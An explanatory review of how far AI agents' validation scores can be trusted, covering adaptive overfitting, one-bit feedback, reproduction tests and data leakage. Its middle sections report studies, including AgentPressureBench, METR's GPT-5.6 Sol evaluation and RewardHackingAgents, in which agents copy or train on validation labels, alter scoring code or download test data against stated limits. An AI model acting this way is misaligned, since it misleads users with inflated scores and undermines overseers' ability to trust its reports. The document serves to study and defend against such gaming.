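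The Ladder works less well if one participant can open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of validation data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that work in parallel and share notes would create the same problem if each had its own Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that another weakness of the Ladder leads to severe overfitting on small samples, where users most need protection.

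### What years of reuse did to real benchmarks

Some teams deliberately tune to a public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Kaggle competition to detect the Higgs boson that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team ranked first on the public data and eighth on the private data. Two studies from 2019 found that such cases were unusual.

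For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for nearly a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

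The pattern of these drops doesn't match overfitting. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They base this on the pattern across models, because they can't separate overfitting from harder images for any single model.

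Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison, because it divides the test data into a public part, which gives participants feedback, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compares scores on the two parts in 120 competitions. Overfitting was typically less than 1 point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test examples, one whose 4,000 examples came from seven people, and one whose public and private data differed systematically. Among the best 10% of submissions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than expected from chance alone, but mostly still small. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers later competitions, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, although some competitions have large gaps.

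Blum and Hardt had already suggested that this may be because people use the test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, in effect applying the Ladder themselves. This may not carry over to agents. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and participants know that a private test set will decide the result. An agent can submit around the clock and may never be scored on a private test set.

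### One bit of feedback per attempt

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, by Bertran, Roth and Wu, tests Blum and Hardt's explanation directly on agents. The agents, instances of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, worked on eight datasets, including census records, gene expression, text and images. The validation data stayed outside the agent's workspace, and a program scored each submitted model.

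In one experiment, the program told the agent only whether a model had beaten its best so far. This one-bit ladder works as follows:

1. Before the run, the user fixes a maximum number of submissions *T* and a maximum number of improvements *K*.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The program computes its validation score and compares it with the best so far.
4. If the new score is higher, the program stores the model and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved". It never reveals the score.
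5. The run ends after *T* submissions or *K* improvements.

Unlike Blum and Hardt's Ladder, this version counts any improvement, however small. Its guarantee comes from counting how many different series of replies the agent could have received. The first submission always counts as an improvement. By the *j*-th improvement, the other *j*−1 must have occurred somewhere among the remaining *T*−1 submissions, so the number of possible histories is at most

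*N*ⱼ = C(*T*−1, *j*−1)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the training data and the agent's random choices held fixed, each history leads to one particular model. The whole list of possible models therefore exists, in principle, before anyone looks at the validation data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to every model on it. At the *j*-th improvement, the validation score differs from the true score by at most

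εⱼ = √( ln(2*N*ⱼ/δⱼ) / (2*n*) )

where δⱼ is the permitted chance of failure at that improvement. For 95% confidence across all seven improvements, Bertran, Roth and Wu divide the total of 0.05 equally, so each δⱼ is 0.05/7. With *T* = 50, the formula gives these limits in percentage points:

| Improvement | Possible histories | *n* = 200 | *n* = 5,000 | *n* = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
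| 2 | 49 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 23.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

If the agent saw all 50 full scores on 5,000 examples, the same counting argument would guarantee only that the reported score is within about 21 points of the true score. One-bit feedback reduces this margin to 4.7 points. With only 200 validation examples, the margin under one-bit feedback is 23.5 points, which is too wide to tell most models apart.

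Longer searches weaken the guarantee only slowly. On an accuracy task, a search with 75 submissions and eight improvements, as in the AutoScientists log, would have a limit of 5.2 points on 5,000 examples. The calculation is valid only if the user chooses *T* and *K* before the run.

For classification, Bertran, Roth and Wu also use a tighter formula that accounts for accuracy varying less from sample to sample when it is far from 50%. With a validation accuracy of 94% on 5,000 images, the true accuracy could be at most 2.5 points lower or 2.0 points higher, instead of 4.7 points either way. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the limits.

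On all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as agents shown full scores, or slightly better. Each condition had only three runs per dataset, so the experiment could have missed small losses. Most tasks also had at least 20,000 training examples, and the agents could have set some aside to compute detailed scores of their own. An agent with little training data might therefore lose more by not seeing the full scores. Computing scores this way wouldn't weaken the guarantee, which concerns only the validation data.

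### Rebuilding the model from a short prompt

The other experiment gave the agent its full scores and limited what it could pass on to another agent. Bertran, Roth and Wu reasoned that a few words should be enough for the second agent to repeat a good result if it came from a sound strategy, but not if it came from fitting particular validation records, because a few words can't carry enough information about those records.

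Each time an agent reached a new best validation score, the test went through these steps:

1. A second agent read the record of the search and summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
2. In up to four rounds, an auditor compared the summary with the original code, and another agent tried writing code from it to expose ambiguities.
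3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only the final prompt, the training data and basic starter code. It had no access to the validation data, the original code or the record of the search.
4. The reproducer trained a model, in at most three attempts and without tuning it.
5. A separate program scored that model on the validation data.

One prompt for sentiment analysis contained only the name of a pretrained language model and its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings. This works because the reproducer can already train such models in the usual way.

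A reproduction counted as a match if its validation score was at most 5% below the original's in relative terms. With 32-token prompts, 38 of the 41 checkpoints matched. Two of the misses were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Prompts of 64 tokens gave the same totals. For one language model with about 30 unusual settings, the team tried shorter prompts with five reproducers each. Performance held down to 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, which left no room for settings such as the batch size.

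The 5% criterion is lenient on easy tasks. Bertran, Roth and Wu also ran reproducers with an empty prompt on six datasets, and these did about as well as the original agent's first attempt. On the census task, they averaged 79.2% on held-out data. The one-bit agent's final validation score on that task was 81.9%, so a match required only about 77.8%, and a reproducer with no description would probably have passed. The same is true of the sentiment task, where the empty prompt gave 91.1% and matching the one-bit agent's final score would require about 89.5%. The eight matches on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that the prompt conveyed a strategy. A match is much stronger evidence on the gene-expression data, where the empty prompt gave 61.8% and the one-bit agent reached 74.9%.

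The formal guarantee for the reproducer is also weak. It covers every possible prompt, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token prompt limits overfitting only to about 20 points. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge that this limit is loose, because useful prompts are a tiny fraction of all token sequences. The test's value therefore depends on whether it catches overfitting in practice.

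### Runs pushed to overfit

To find out, they encouraged agents to overfit. They placed the validation examples and labels in the workspace and told the agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. The agents responded by training on the validation data.

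Of the 102 checkpoints from these runs, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the held-out score, again in relative terms. The team then tried to reproduce every checkpoint from a 128-token prompt and raised an alarm if the original validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted (gap above 10%) | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted by this definition | 6 | 58 |

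The test flagged every overfitted checkpoint (100% recall), and 38 of its 44 alarms were correct (86% precision).

A user shouldn't expect the same precision in ordinary work, because more than a third of these checkpoints were overfitted by design. If 5% of an agent's results were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 tests would produce 50 correct alarms and about 89 false ones, so only 36% of the alarms would be correct.

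The perfect recall is also less impressive because the test faced only severe cases. A short prompt cannot pass on the large advantage that a model gains from training on the validation labels. If a reproducer does about as well as the original model did on held-out data, a gap of more than 10% will nearly always exceed the alarm's 5% limit. Milder overfitting can go undetected. For example, a search that inflates the score from 81% to 84% creates a relative gap of less than 4%, so a reproducer that reaches 81% would raise no alarm. Inflation from 81% to 87% would raise an alarm, but the table would count it as false. Some of the six false alarms may have been overfitting of this kind.

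Anyone with a good held-out set could find these cases more directly by scoring the original model on it. The researchers used this method to decide which checkpoints were overfitted. Reproduction is more useful when labelled data are scarce. Information about the validation data reaches the reproducer only through the short prompt, so its validation score is nearly as trustworthy as a held-out score. The user therefore doesn't have to set aside more data.

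### What can still go wrong

The one-bit ladder's guarantee applies to the model the agent built, while the reproduction guarantee applies only to the reproducer's model. A close match only suggests that the original is sound too. A user who wants the stronger assurance would need to deploy the reproduced model, even if it scores slightly worse.

Both guarantees also fail if information about the validation data reaches the agent in some other way. A supervisor can easily leak it by looking at the hidden scores and advising the agent which approach to pursue. Starting a second run with notes from the first has a similar effect. With two linked runs of 50 submissions and seven improvements each, the larger number of combined histories raises the limit on 5,000 examples from 4.7 to about 6.2 points. AIRA2's protocol also hides the validation labels, but it returns the full score and so doesn't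 get this guarantee.

Pretraining is harder to control, because the language model may have seen the validation records, or discussions of them, before the experiment began. Bertran, Roth and Wu argue that this is unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved gradually and very short prompts failed. This is only partial evidence, since a model could remember something useful about a dataset without knowing the best solution from the start. The researchers also banned pretrained image models in the ImageNet experiment, because those models might have been trained on the validation images.

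A subtler version of the same problem arises because most of the datasets are well-known benchmarks, and the validation sets for several came from the standard test data. Standard advice on training image classifiers reflects years of results on those same test images, and a short prompt can call up that advice. The study by Recht and colleagues suggests that this caused little overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is less of a concern for the gene-expression dataset because it is synthetic, and all four of its checkpoints matched. Data collected after the language model's training would be a better test.

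Neither method detects a fault that the training and validation data share. Suppose a table for predicting flight delays includes the actual arrival time, which nobody knows before departure. The agent and the reproducer will both use that column, and the reproduced score will match. The one-bit ladder will correctly guarantee that the model does well on more records with the same column, but the model will be useless for predicting delays in advance.

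### What the checks cost

One-bit feedback requires no extra training runs, but the user needs a program that hides the validation labels and scores from the agent. The search may also stop at the seventh improvement when an eighth was possible. The agent loses information that could help it find mistakes, because a script whose accuracy has dropped to 50% because of a bug gets the same reply as one that scored a tenth of a point below the best result so far.

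Reproduction requires one to three extra training runs, plus language-model calls to write and audit the prompt. For the final result of a 50-run search, this adds 2% to 6% to the number of training runs. Repeating the test with five reproducers, to average out differences between runs, would add 10% to 30%. Testing every improvement along the way multiplies the number of extra runs again. Bertran, Roth and Wu limited each training run to between five and ten minutes on graphics processors, with some runs using eight at once. For a model that takes a day to train, a single reproduction takes at least another day, and after each false alarm the user also has to find out why the scores differ.

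## When the agent raises the score by using the evaluation labels

Bertran, Roth and Wu pushed agents to overfit by telling them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. An agent may also train on the validation labels, or copy them, when a user just keeps asking for a better score. This is score exploitation, which raises the reported score through a shortcut that doesn't improve performance on new data.

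Score exploitation can distort a score much more than selection inflation does. On 200 examples, the best of 50 scripts that don't use the evaluation labels scores about 6 points too high, while a script that uses them can score 100% however bad its model is.

Chen and colleagues study exploitation that relies on labels in the agent's workspace. They count a run as exploitative if the code from at least one round uses the validation labels as a shortcut.

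### The census pilot

In their pilot, the census experiment described earlier, the agent could read the labels of the 200 validation records. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 five times each. In all ten runs the agent exploited the labels and the validation score reached 100%, while mean accuracy on the hidden records stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6, often after several ordinary attempts.

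In a script that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the agent still trained an ordinary model and used its predictions wherever the answers were missing. This may be why hidden accuracy didn't collapse. A user would have received a usable model with a meaningless score. The user also couldn't have used the score to improve the model, because a score of 100% doesn't show whether the latest version is better than the previous one.

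The pilot came close to inviting this behaviour. The prompt mentioned that the evaluation file contained the labels, and no instruction forbade using them. The feedback after each round set a target of 95% and, when the score was lower, suggested "any other technique". A model with a true accuracy of 81% would have to score five standard errors above that to reach 95% on 200 records, so an agent working honestly had almost no chance of meeting the target. The result is good evidence that these agents will use the labels when nothing else can satisfy the user, but weaker evidence about what they do when the target is reachable.

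### AgentPressureBench

For a larger test, Chen and colleagues built AgentPressureBench from 34 Kaggle datasets: ten of tables, 12 of text and 12 of images. Each task starts as a small repository with a working but weak pipeline. A run then goes through these steps:

1. The agent reads the task description, which mentions that the validation file includes labels and that a hidden evaluator will also score the model on other data.
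2. It reads and edits files, with up to ten actions per round, and then requests a score.
3. A program trains and scores the pipeline on both the validation data and the hidden data.
4. A simulated user reports only the validation score and demands a better one, in fixed wording.
5. The run ends when the validation score is perfect or after 30 rounds.

They tested 13 agents, each built on a different language model from the GPT, Claude, LLaMA or DeepSeek families, and ran each agent three times on each of 34 tasks. The 1,326 runs cost at least $18,600. They found that agents exploited the labels in 403 runs (30%), including at least one run on every task. The agent built on LLaMA 3.3 70B was the only one that never did.

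The paper's conclusion gives 462 exploitative runs, but the 403 reported in its results is probably right. Chen and colleagues kept 403 in the abstract listed for the ICML conference, and it fits the rates for each model family. The GPT and Claude rates imply about 388 exploitative runs, so a total of 403 leaves about 15 among the 408 runs by LLaMA and DeepSeek models. A total of 462 would leave about 74, or 18%, although the paper describes exploitation by those models as rare.

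The GPT and Claude agents differed in how they used the labels:

| | GPT agents | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with exploitation | 61.0% | 27.3% |
| Median round of first exploitation | 7 | 10 |
| Most common pattern, as a share of exploitative rounds | Copying the labels into the predictions (94.1%) | Training on the labels (70.8%) |
| Exploitative runs that ended with a perfect score | 93.2% | 66.9% |

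Rates within each family vary widely around these averages. Chen and colleagues report exploitation in 97.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Together with the paper's other figures, these rates imply only about 15% for GPT-5.2 and about 18% for the other four Claude models combined. A user therefore can't infer much about a new model from its family.

How the agent uses the labels affects whether the user notices. Copying them produces a perfect score, which should make anyone suspicious on a task where people never get one. Training on them can raise the score by a few points, which looks like ordinary progress. About 84% of the exploitative GPT and Claude runs ended with a perfect score, so a user who disbelieved perfect scores would have caught most of them. The share would probably be lower with real users, who might be satisfied at 90%, because the simulated user kept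 asking for more until the score was perfect.

The line between exploitation and normal work isn't always sharp. In the pilot, Chen and colleagues allowed agents to tune settings on the validation data, which is its normal use, but in the benchmark they classified such tuning as a pattern of exploitation. It appears in only 9.6% of the exploitative rounds, often alongside another pattern, so including it can't have changed the total by much.

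### Do more capable agents exploit more?

To compare agents across tasks with different metrics, Chen and colleagues ranked them on each task by their best hidden score. With *K* agents, they converted each rank into

*z* = 1 − (rank − 1) / (*K* − 1)

so the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0. An agent's capability is its average *z* over the tasks. They then computed the Spearman correlation between capability and the rate of exploitation, which is 1 if both put the agents in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. For 13 agents, 0.72 means that an agent's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about three places, compared with about five for unrelated rankings.

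The paper's abstract gives only 0.77, the highest value across the different numbers of rounds. The value after 30 rounds wasn't picked for being high, so it is safer to quote. Exploitation may also have lowered this value. Many GPT-5.4 runs reached a perfect score early and stopped, which left fewer rounds to improve the model. GPT-5.4 is a strong model, but its capability score was only 0.58.

Thirteen agents from four families are also a small and uneven sample. The agents that rarely exploited were mostly LLaMA models, which differ from the GPT and Claude models in age and training as well as capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence on capability and exploitation as mixed. A report by the coding-tool company Cursor found that more capable models generally exploit more, except among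 GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same, except among Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, found the opposite. None of these measured quite the same behaviour as AgentPressureBench, and the differences between model families may be larger than any general effect of capability.

### How reliable is the count?

All these rates depend on language models' judgements of the code. GPT-5 mini reviewed every round, and GPT-5.4 then examined the rounds that GPT-5 mini had flagged. To check GPT-5.4, four people labelled a random sample of 216 rounds. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 197 of the 214 rounds in the comparison (92.1%). It missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised two false alarms, so the true number of exploitative rounds is probably higher than the reported 1,107.

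False alarms can't explain much of the total number of runs counted as exploitative, unless the judges make more mistakes on the more complicated code of stronger agents. One flagged round is enough to label a whole run, so if the judges wrongly flagged 1% of honest rounds, an honest run of 30 rounds would have a 26% chance of counting as exploitative. At that rate, they would have flagged about 27 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's 102 runs, but they flagged none.

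### Pressure from the user

Chen and colleagues then varied the tone of the simulated user. For each tone, they ran four agents once on each of three tasks, one from each type of data, for a total of only 12 runs. Two agents ran on Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two on GPT models (5.4 and 5.3 Codex). At low pressure, the user made requests like "Please try another clean improvement". At high pressure, the setting in the main benchmark, the user wrote "Push harder and beat the current best now!!!" The most hostile setting added insults and swearing.

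| Pressure | Exploited by round 5 | Mean round of first exploitation | Hidden performance (0 to 1, by rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

On average, the first exploitation came more than 15 rounds earlier under high pressure than under low pressure. This average probably mixes whether runs exploited the labels with how soon they did, because a run that never did so can only be counted as if it first did at the round limit. The counts of runs with exploitation by round 5 are easier to interpret. If pressure made no difference, a gap as large as three runs against nine would occur about 4% of the time. The apparent recovery under hostile messages is much less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 20% of the time.

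At low pressure, the user asked for a "clean" improvement, which an agent might take as a hint to avoid shortcuts. The experiment can't separate the effect of this hint from the effect of a calmer tone.

More pressure didn't produce better models. According to the paper's text, hidden performance peaked at medium pressure, but its results table and the project page by Chen and colleagues both show the highest value at low pressure. Part of the decline probably occurs because a perfect score ends the run, so an agent that exploits the labels in round 4 may have spent only three rounds on the actual problem. The performance figures are based on ranks, so they don't show how much worse the models were.

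### Telling the agent not to do it

Chen and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt, using the same 12 combinations and high pressure. The first was a soft reminder to treat the labels as part of a held-out test split "rather than training or tuning data". The second explicitly banned using them "for training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction" and asked for improvements that should carry over to the hidden data.

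All 12 runs with the default prompt were exploitative. With the soft reminder, nine were (75%), a reduction small enough to be chance. With the ban, only one was (8.3%), a reduction too large to be chance. But with only 12 runs, that 8.3% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 38%.

Two runs show the difference between the ban and the soft reminder. On a task to convert written Russian into its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally copied the answers and scored 100% on the validation data and 97% on the hidden data. Under the ban, it proposed the same shortcut, reread the instruction and dropped the idea. It then scored 97% on both, so the ban made the validation score accurate without lowering the hidden score. On a task to locate characters in images of Japanese script, Claude Opus 4.6 received the soft reminder and decided not to train on the labels, but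 it still copied them into its predictions. It got a perfect validation score but scored 0.01 out of 1 on the hidden data.

The soft reminder mentioned training and tuning but not copying, so Claude Opus 4.6 arguably followed it as worded. Some of the exploitation probably comes from misunderstanding what the user wants rather than from disobedience, since the default prompt never prohibited using the labels and an explicit prohibition nearly always worked. But the agents had been told in the task description that a hidden evaluator would also score their work, and copying the labels could not raise that score. The reported score is equally misleading to a user who relies on it, whether the agent disobeyed or misunderstood.

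Instructions haven't worked as well elsewhere. Rogero reproduces results published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR observed exploitation in 80% of attempts both with its original prompt and after adding "Please do not cheat." Asking the model not to "reward hack", a common term for exploitation, lowered the rate to 70%. Asking it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%. The models and tasks differ from those in AgentPressureBench, but the results may also differ because Chen and colleagues' instruction was more specific. It named the data that the agent must not use and the ways in which it must not use them, whereas an agent told not to "cheat" has to decide what counts as cheating.

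*PostTrainBench* (2026) has agents improve language models by further training. An audit found that agents violated limits set in the prompt. A language-model judge raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning the use of test material in training, across five agents. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in any run. Most often, the agents had downloaded the benchmark's evaluation data from the public website Hugging Face and trained on it. Similar data may be online for any well-known dataset, so a user may also have to restrict the agent's internet access.

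### Removing access

AgentPressureBench deliberately leaves the labels in the workspace. The obvious remedy is to remove them, as in AIRA2's protocol, and have a separate program compute the score. The agent then can't copy the validation labels or train on them, unless it can get them from somewhere else. A ban in the prompt takes only one sentence to write, but it works only if the agent obeys it in every round. The findings are most relevant to users who hand over all their labelled data in one file, or who let the agent create its own validation set.

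Hiding the labels doesn't protect the program that computes the score. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) treats changes to the scoring code and access to held-out data as separate risks. Its experiments cover three tasks and two language models. When agents could edit everything in the workspace, scripted attacks of both kinds succeeded. Protecting only the scoring code or only the data stopped one kind of attack, while protecting both stopped both kinds. Without scripted attacks, agents attempted to alter the scoring in about half of the episodes. Locking the scoring code eliminated these attempts but added a median of 25% to 31% to the running time.

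Locking the scoring code also prevents useful repairs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code and keeps the versions that do best on hidden data. During one run, AIDE² found that a scoring script crashed on every test case if any one failed, and it added a patch to prevent this. The change was helpful, but an agent with permission to make it could also make a harmful one. Someone should therefore review any change to the scoring code, whatever reason the agent gives.

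In the same study, Srikanth and colleagues tested whether choosing agents by hidden scores makes exploitation less common. They had successive versions of the agent speed up small programs for graphics processors, a type of task not used in the selection. Each agent saw its program's speed in an isolated test. The researchers then used the program in training complete models to measure how much of the speedup remained. They found exploitation in 55% of 38 test cases for the original agent, 32% for the final one, and 39% for a version developed by the company's engineers.

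The final agent's prompts also included a reminder that a hidden test would decide the score, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which changes had reduced exploitation. These tasks had no labels to copy, but about a third of the cases remained exploitative because the speed test didn't fully measure what the user wanted.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since Chen and colleagues ran their tests, but the evidence on these models comes mostly from general programming tasks. According to Rogero, Cursor had a language model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieving a solution resembles using the validation labels because both can raise the score without demonstrating that the agent can solve a new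 problem.

Rates from benchmarks shouldn't be applied directly to everyday use, where a user can correct the agent and may not push for a higher number 30 times in a row. Rogero also cites an analysis in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding conversations for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, but severe cases made up just under 2%.

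### One set of runs, three results

METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much exploitation can distort a measurement (METR, 2026). METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model would succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR's staff run an agent six times on each task, fit a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and find where the curve crosses 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

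GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depends on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
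|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those runs are discarded and 80% if they count as successes. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is therefore below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, and above 16 hours otherwise.

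Each treatment also relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure ignores that the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining ones are representative, but for GPT-5.6 Sol doing so left no data on several long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass the test by any means. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its tasks are also unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, which rules out the two larger estimates.

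The choice changes how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would be far beyond both. METR concluded from other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

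A score computed automatically from runs that nobody has read counts undetected cheating as success. A user who sees only an agent's validation score is in the same position as someone who sees only the figure of 270 hours. The number might be right if the agent never cheated, but the user can't tell whether it did from the number alone. AgentPressureBench has a more extreme case, in which discarding GPT-5.4's exploitative runs would leave only three of its 102 runs.

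When an agent steals the answer to a programming task, METR learns little about whether it could have solved the task. But an agent that copies validation labels while building a predictive model still produces a pipeline, which the user can score on held-out data. In the census pilot, this would have replaced the false 100% with about 81%, without anyone reading the code. On the Japanese script task, it would have shown that the pipeline was useless on new images.

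METR has to examine the runs themselves. Its staff use language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs among roughly 1,000, then several people review the flagged ones. The whole evaluation, including setup and reruns, typically takes at least one to two weeks. Even the estimate of 11.3 hours depends on this search, because any cheating run the reviewers missed still counts as a success.

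## Data leakage that a held-out score does not reveal

A held-out score reveals copied validation labels, but it does not reveal a fault that the held-out records share, such as the arrival-time column in the flight-delay example. That column is a form of data leakage, which occurs when the training data or the features contain information that would not be available for new cases.

### Which leaks a random held-out set exposes

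If the user sets aside a random fifth of the records before the agent starts, as in the census experiment, the held-out score reveals some leaks but not others, depending on how they arise.

An agent may prepare all its records together before splitting them, for example by rescaling age using the average over both the training and the validation records. *REFORMS* (2023), a checklist for reporting research that uses machine learning, counts this as leakage because information about the test features enters the training data. Rescaling usually has a tiny effect, but choosing features using all the records can greatly inflate the score, as in the simulation by Dwork and colleagues. If the user removed some records beforehand, the score on those records reveals the inflation because they played no part in the preparation. If the agent receives the whole table and makes its own held-out set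 after preparing the data, both the validation score and the held-out score are inflated.

Related records cause a leak that random splitting spreads evenly across the validation and held-out sets. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in the census table have a near-duplicate elsewhere in it, and the model trains on 600 records. About 18% of the validation records then have a near-duplicate in the training set. If the model gets all of these right from memory and 81% of the others, its validation score is 84.4%. The held-out score is also 84.4%, because held-out records have near-duplicates in the training set at the same rate, but the model will score 81% on new people.

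Some features record the outcome or people's response to it. *REFORMS* mentions a medical model that used whether a patient had been prescribed antibiotics. If the model is meant to warn of an infection, the prescription often means a doctor has already found it. Hospitals have this information for every past patient, so the feature improves predictions equally on training, validation and held-out records.

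Data from the future can also help to predict the past. For example, a price might move up or down at random by about 10 a day. If a random split puts 80% of the days in the training set, 64% of the held-out days will have both the day before and the day after in that set. The best guess for those held-out days is the average of those two prices, with a typical error of 10/√2, or about 7. A real forecast for 30 days ahead has a typical error of 10 × √30, or about 55. The validation days are just as easy to predict as the held-out ones, so comparing the two scores does not reveal the leak.

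Filtering by the outcome is easier to overlook. *Three Subtle Examples of Data Leakage* describes a project to predict lot prices, in which the plan was to discard all lots above $1,000 before building or testing a model. In use, nobody would know which lots to discard, because the model has to predict the price. The revised plan was to train on every lot and report performance only for those with a predicted price below $1,000, a rule that a user can apply before knowing the actual price.

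| Leak | Does a random held-out set expose it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation fitted on training and validation records together | Yes, if the user removed the held-out records first | The held-out score |
| Duplicates or related records | No | Keeping each group on one side of the split |
| Features recorded after the outcome | No | Checking when each value becomes known |
| Future data used to predict the past | No | Training on earlier records and testing on later ones |
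| Filtering by the outcome | No, if the filter came before the split | Testing on unfiltered records |

A larger held-out set doesn't help where the table says no. It only estimates the wrong number more precisely.

### Researchers make the same mistakes

Leakage was common long before agents built pipelines. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, surveyed earlier reviews and sorted the cases into eight types, from textbook errors to open research problems. According to *REFORMS*, the survey found leakage in hundreds of papers across 17 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* later put the number at about 650 papers and suggested that this is a vast underestimate. In many fields, researchers who looked for leakage systematically found it in most of the studies they sampled.

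Kapoor and Narayanan then tried to reproduce research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed to do much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that claimed such an advantage failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better. They report that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. This matters for anyone supervising an agent, because the agent usually provides only a score and a well-written summary of its method.

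### LeakBench

An agent that can choose its own features has a reason to pick leaking ones, since they raise its score. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, tested how often agents do this when they build models to predict whether a hospital patient will die during the stay. They used three datasets:

| Data | Share of patients who died | Time of prediction | Columns that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
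| Synthetic patients at several hospitals | About 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, real records from one centre (430,731 admissions) | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| Real records from 12 Chinese hospitals (1.79 million admissions) | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

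In a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die, length of stay is a source of leakage because nobody knows it until the patient leaves or dies. The records contain it for every past patient, so an agent that looks for useful columns will find that it predicts death well.

A program called the verifier checks the finished model. Each task has a prediction time *t*, and each column *j* has a time *t*ⱼ at which its value becomes known. The column is valid if *t*ⱼ ≤ *t*. A feature that the agent computes from several columns is valid only if all of those columns are valid, and the verifier rejects any computed feature whose sources the agent doesn't declare. The verifier then refits the same pipeline without the invalid features to measure how much they contributed. Bao and colleagues kept each patient's records on one side of the split and scored the finished models on a final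 test set that the agents never saw, so the inflated scores below are held-out scores.

The first experiment used a selection procedure with no language model, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the validation score most. On the synthetic data, it selected every leaking column in all ten runs, adding the first at about the third step. Optimising a validation score is therefore enough to produce leakage, without any misunderstanding or intent by an agent.

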